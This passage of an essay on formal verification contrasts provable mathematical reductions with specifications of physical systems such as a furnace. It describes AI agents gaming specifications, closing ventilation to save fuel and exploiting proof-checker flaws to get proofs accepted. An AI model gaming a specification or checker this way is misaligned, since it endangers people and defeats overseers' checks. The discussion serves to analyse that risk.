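"Safe" has no comparable definition. Vassilev notes that there is no universal definition of good and bad behaviour for language models, and so defines them relative to whatever policy an organization adopts. The furnace's specification mentions only the temperature. An agent that saves fuel by closing the ventilation would satisfy it while the room filled with carbon monoxide. The designers can add a clause about ventilation, but no theorem will show when the specification is complete.

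World models raise a further difficulty because they make claims about the physical world, such as that a valve will never stick. Engineers can test such a claim but cannot prove it. The reduction of WKL₀ to PRA doesn't have this difficulty, because the conservation theorem is about strings of symbols and no physical event can make it false.

A mathematician working in WKL₀ also has no reason to look for flaws in Sieg's procedure. An AI system rewarded for getting its proofs accepted may find such flaws even if no one intended it to, because exploiting one can be easier than finding a correct proof. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two checkers but did little damage, because people could examine it afterwards and repair the kernel. An agent that exploits a gap in the specification for a furnace could start a fire, and correcting the specification afterwards would not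 reverse the damage.
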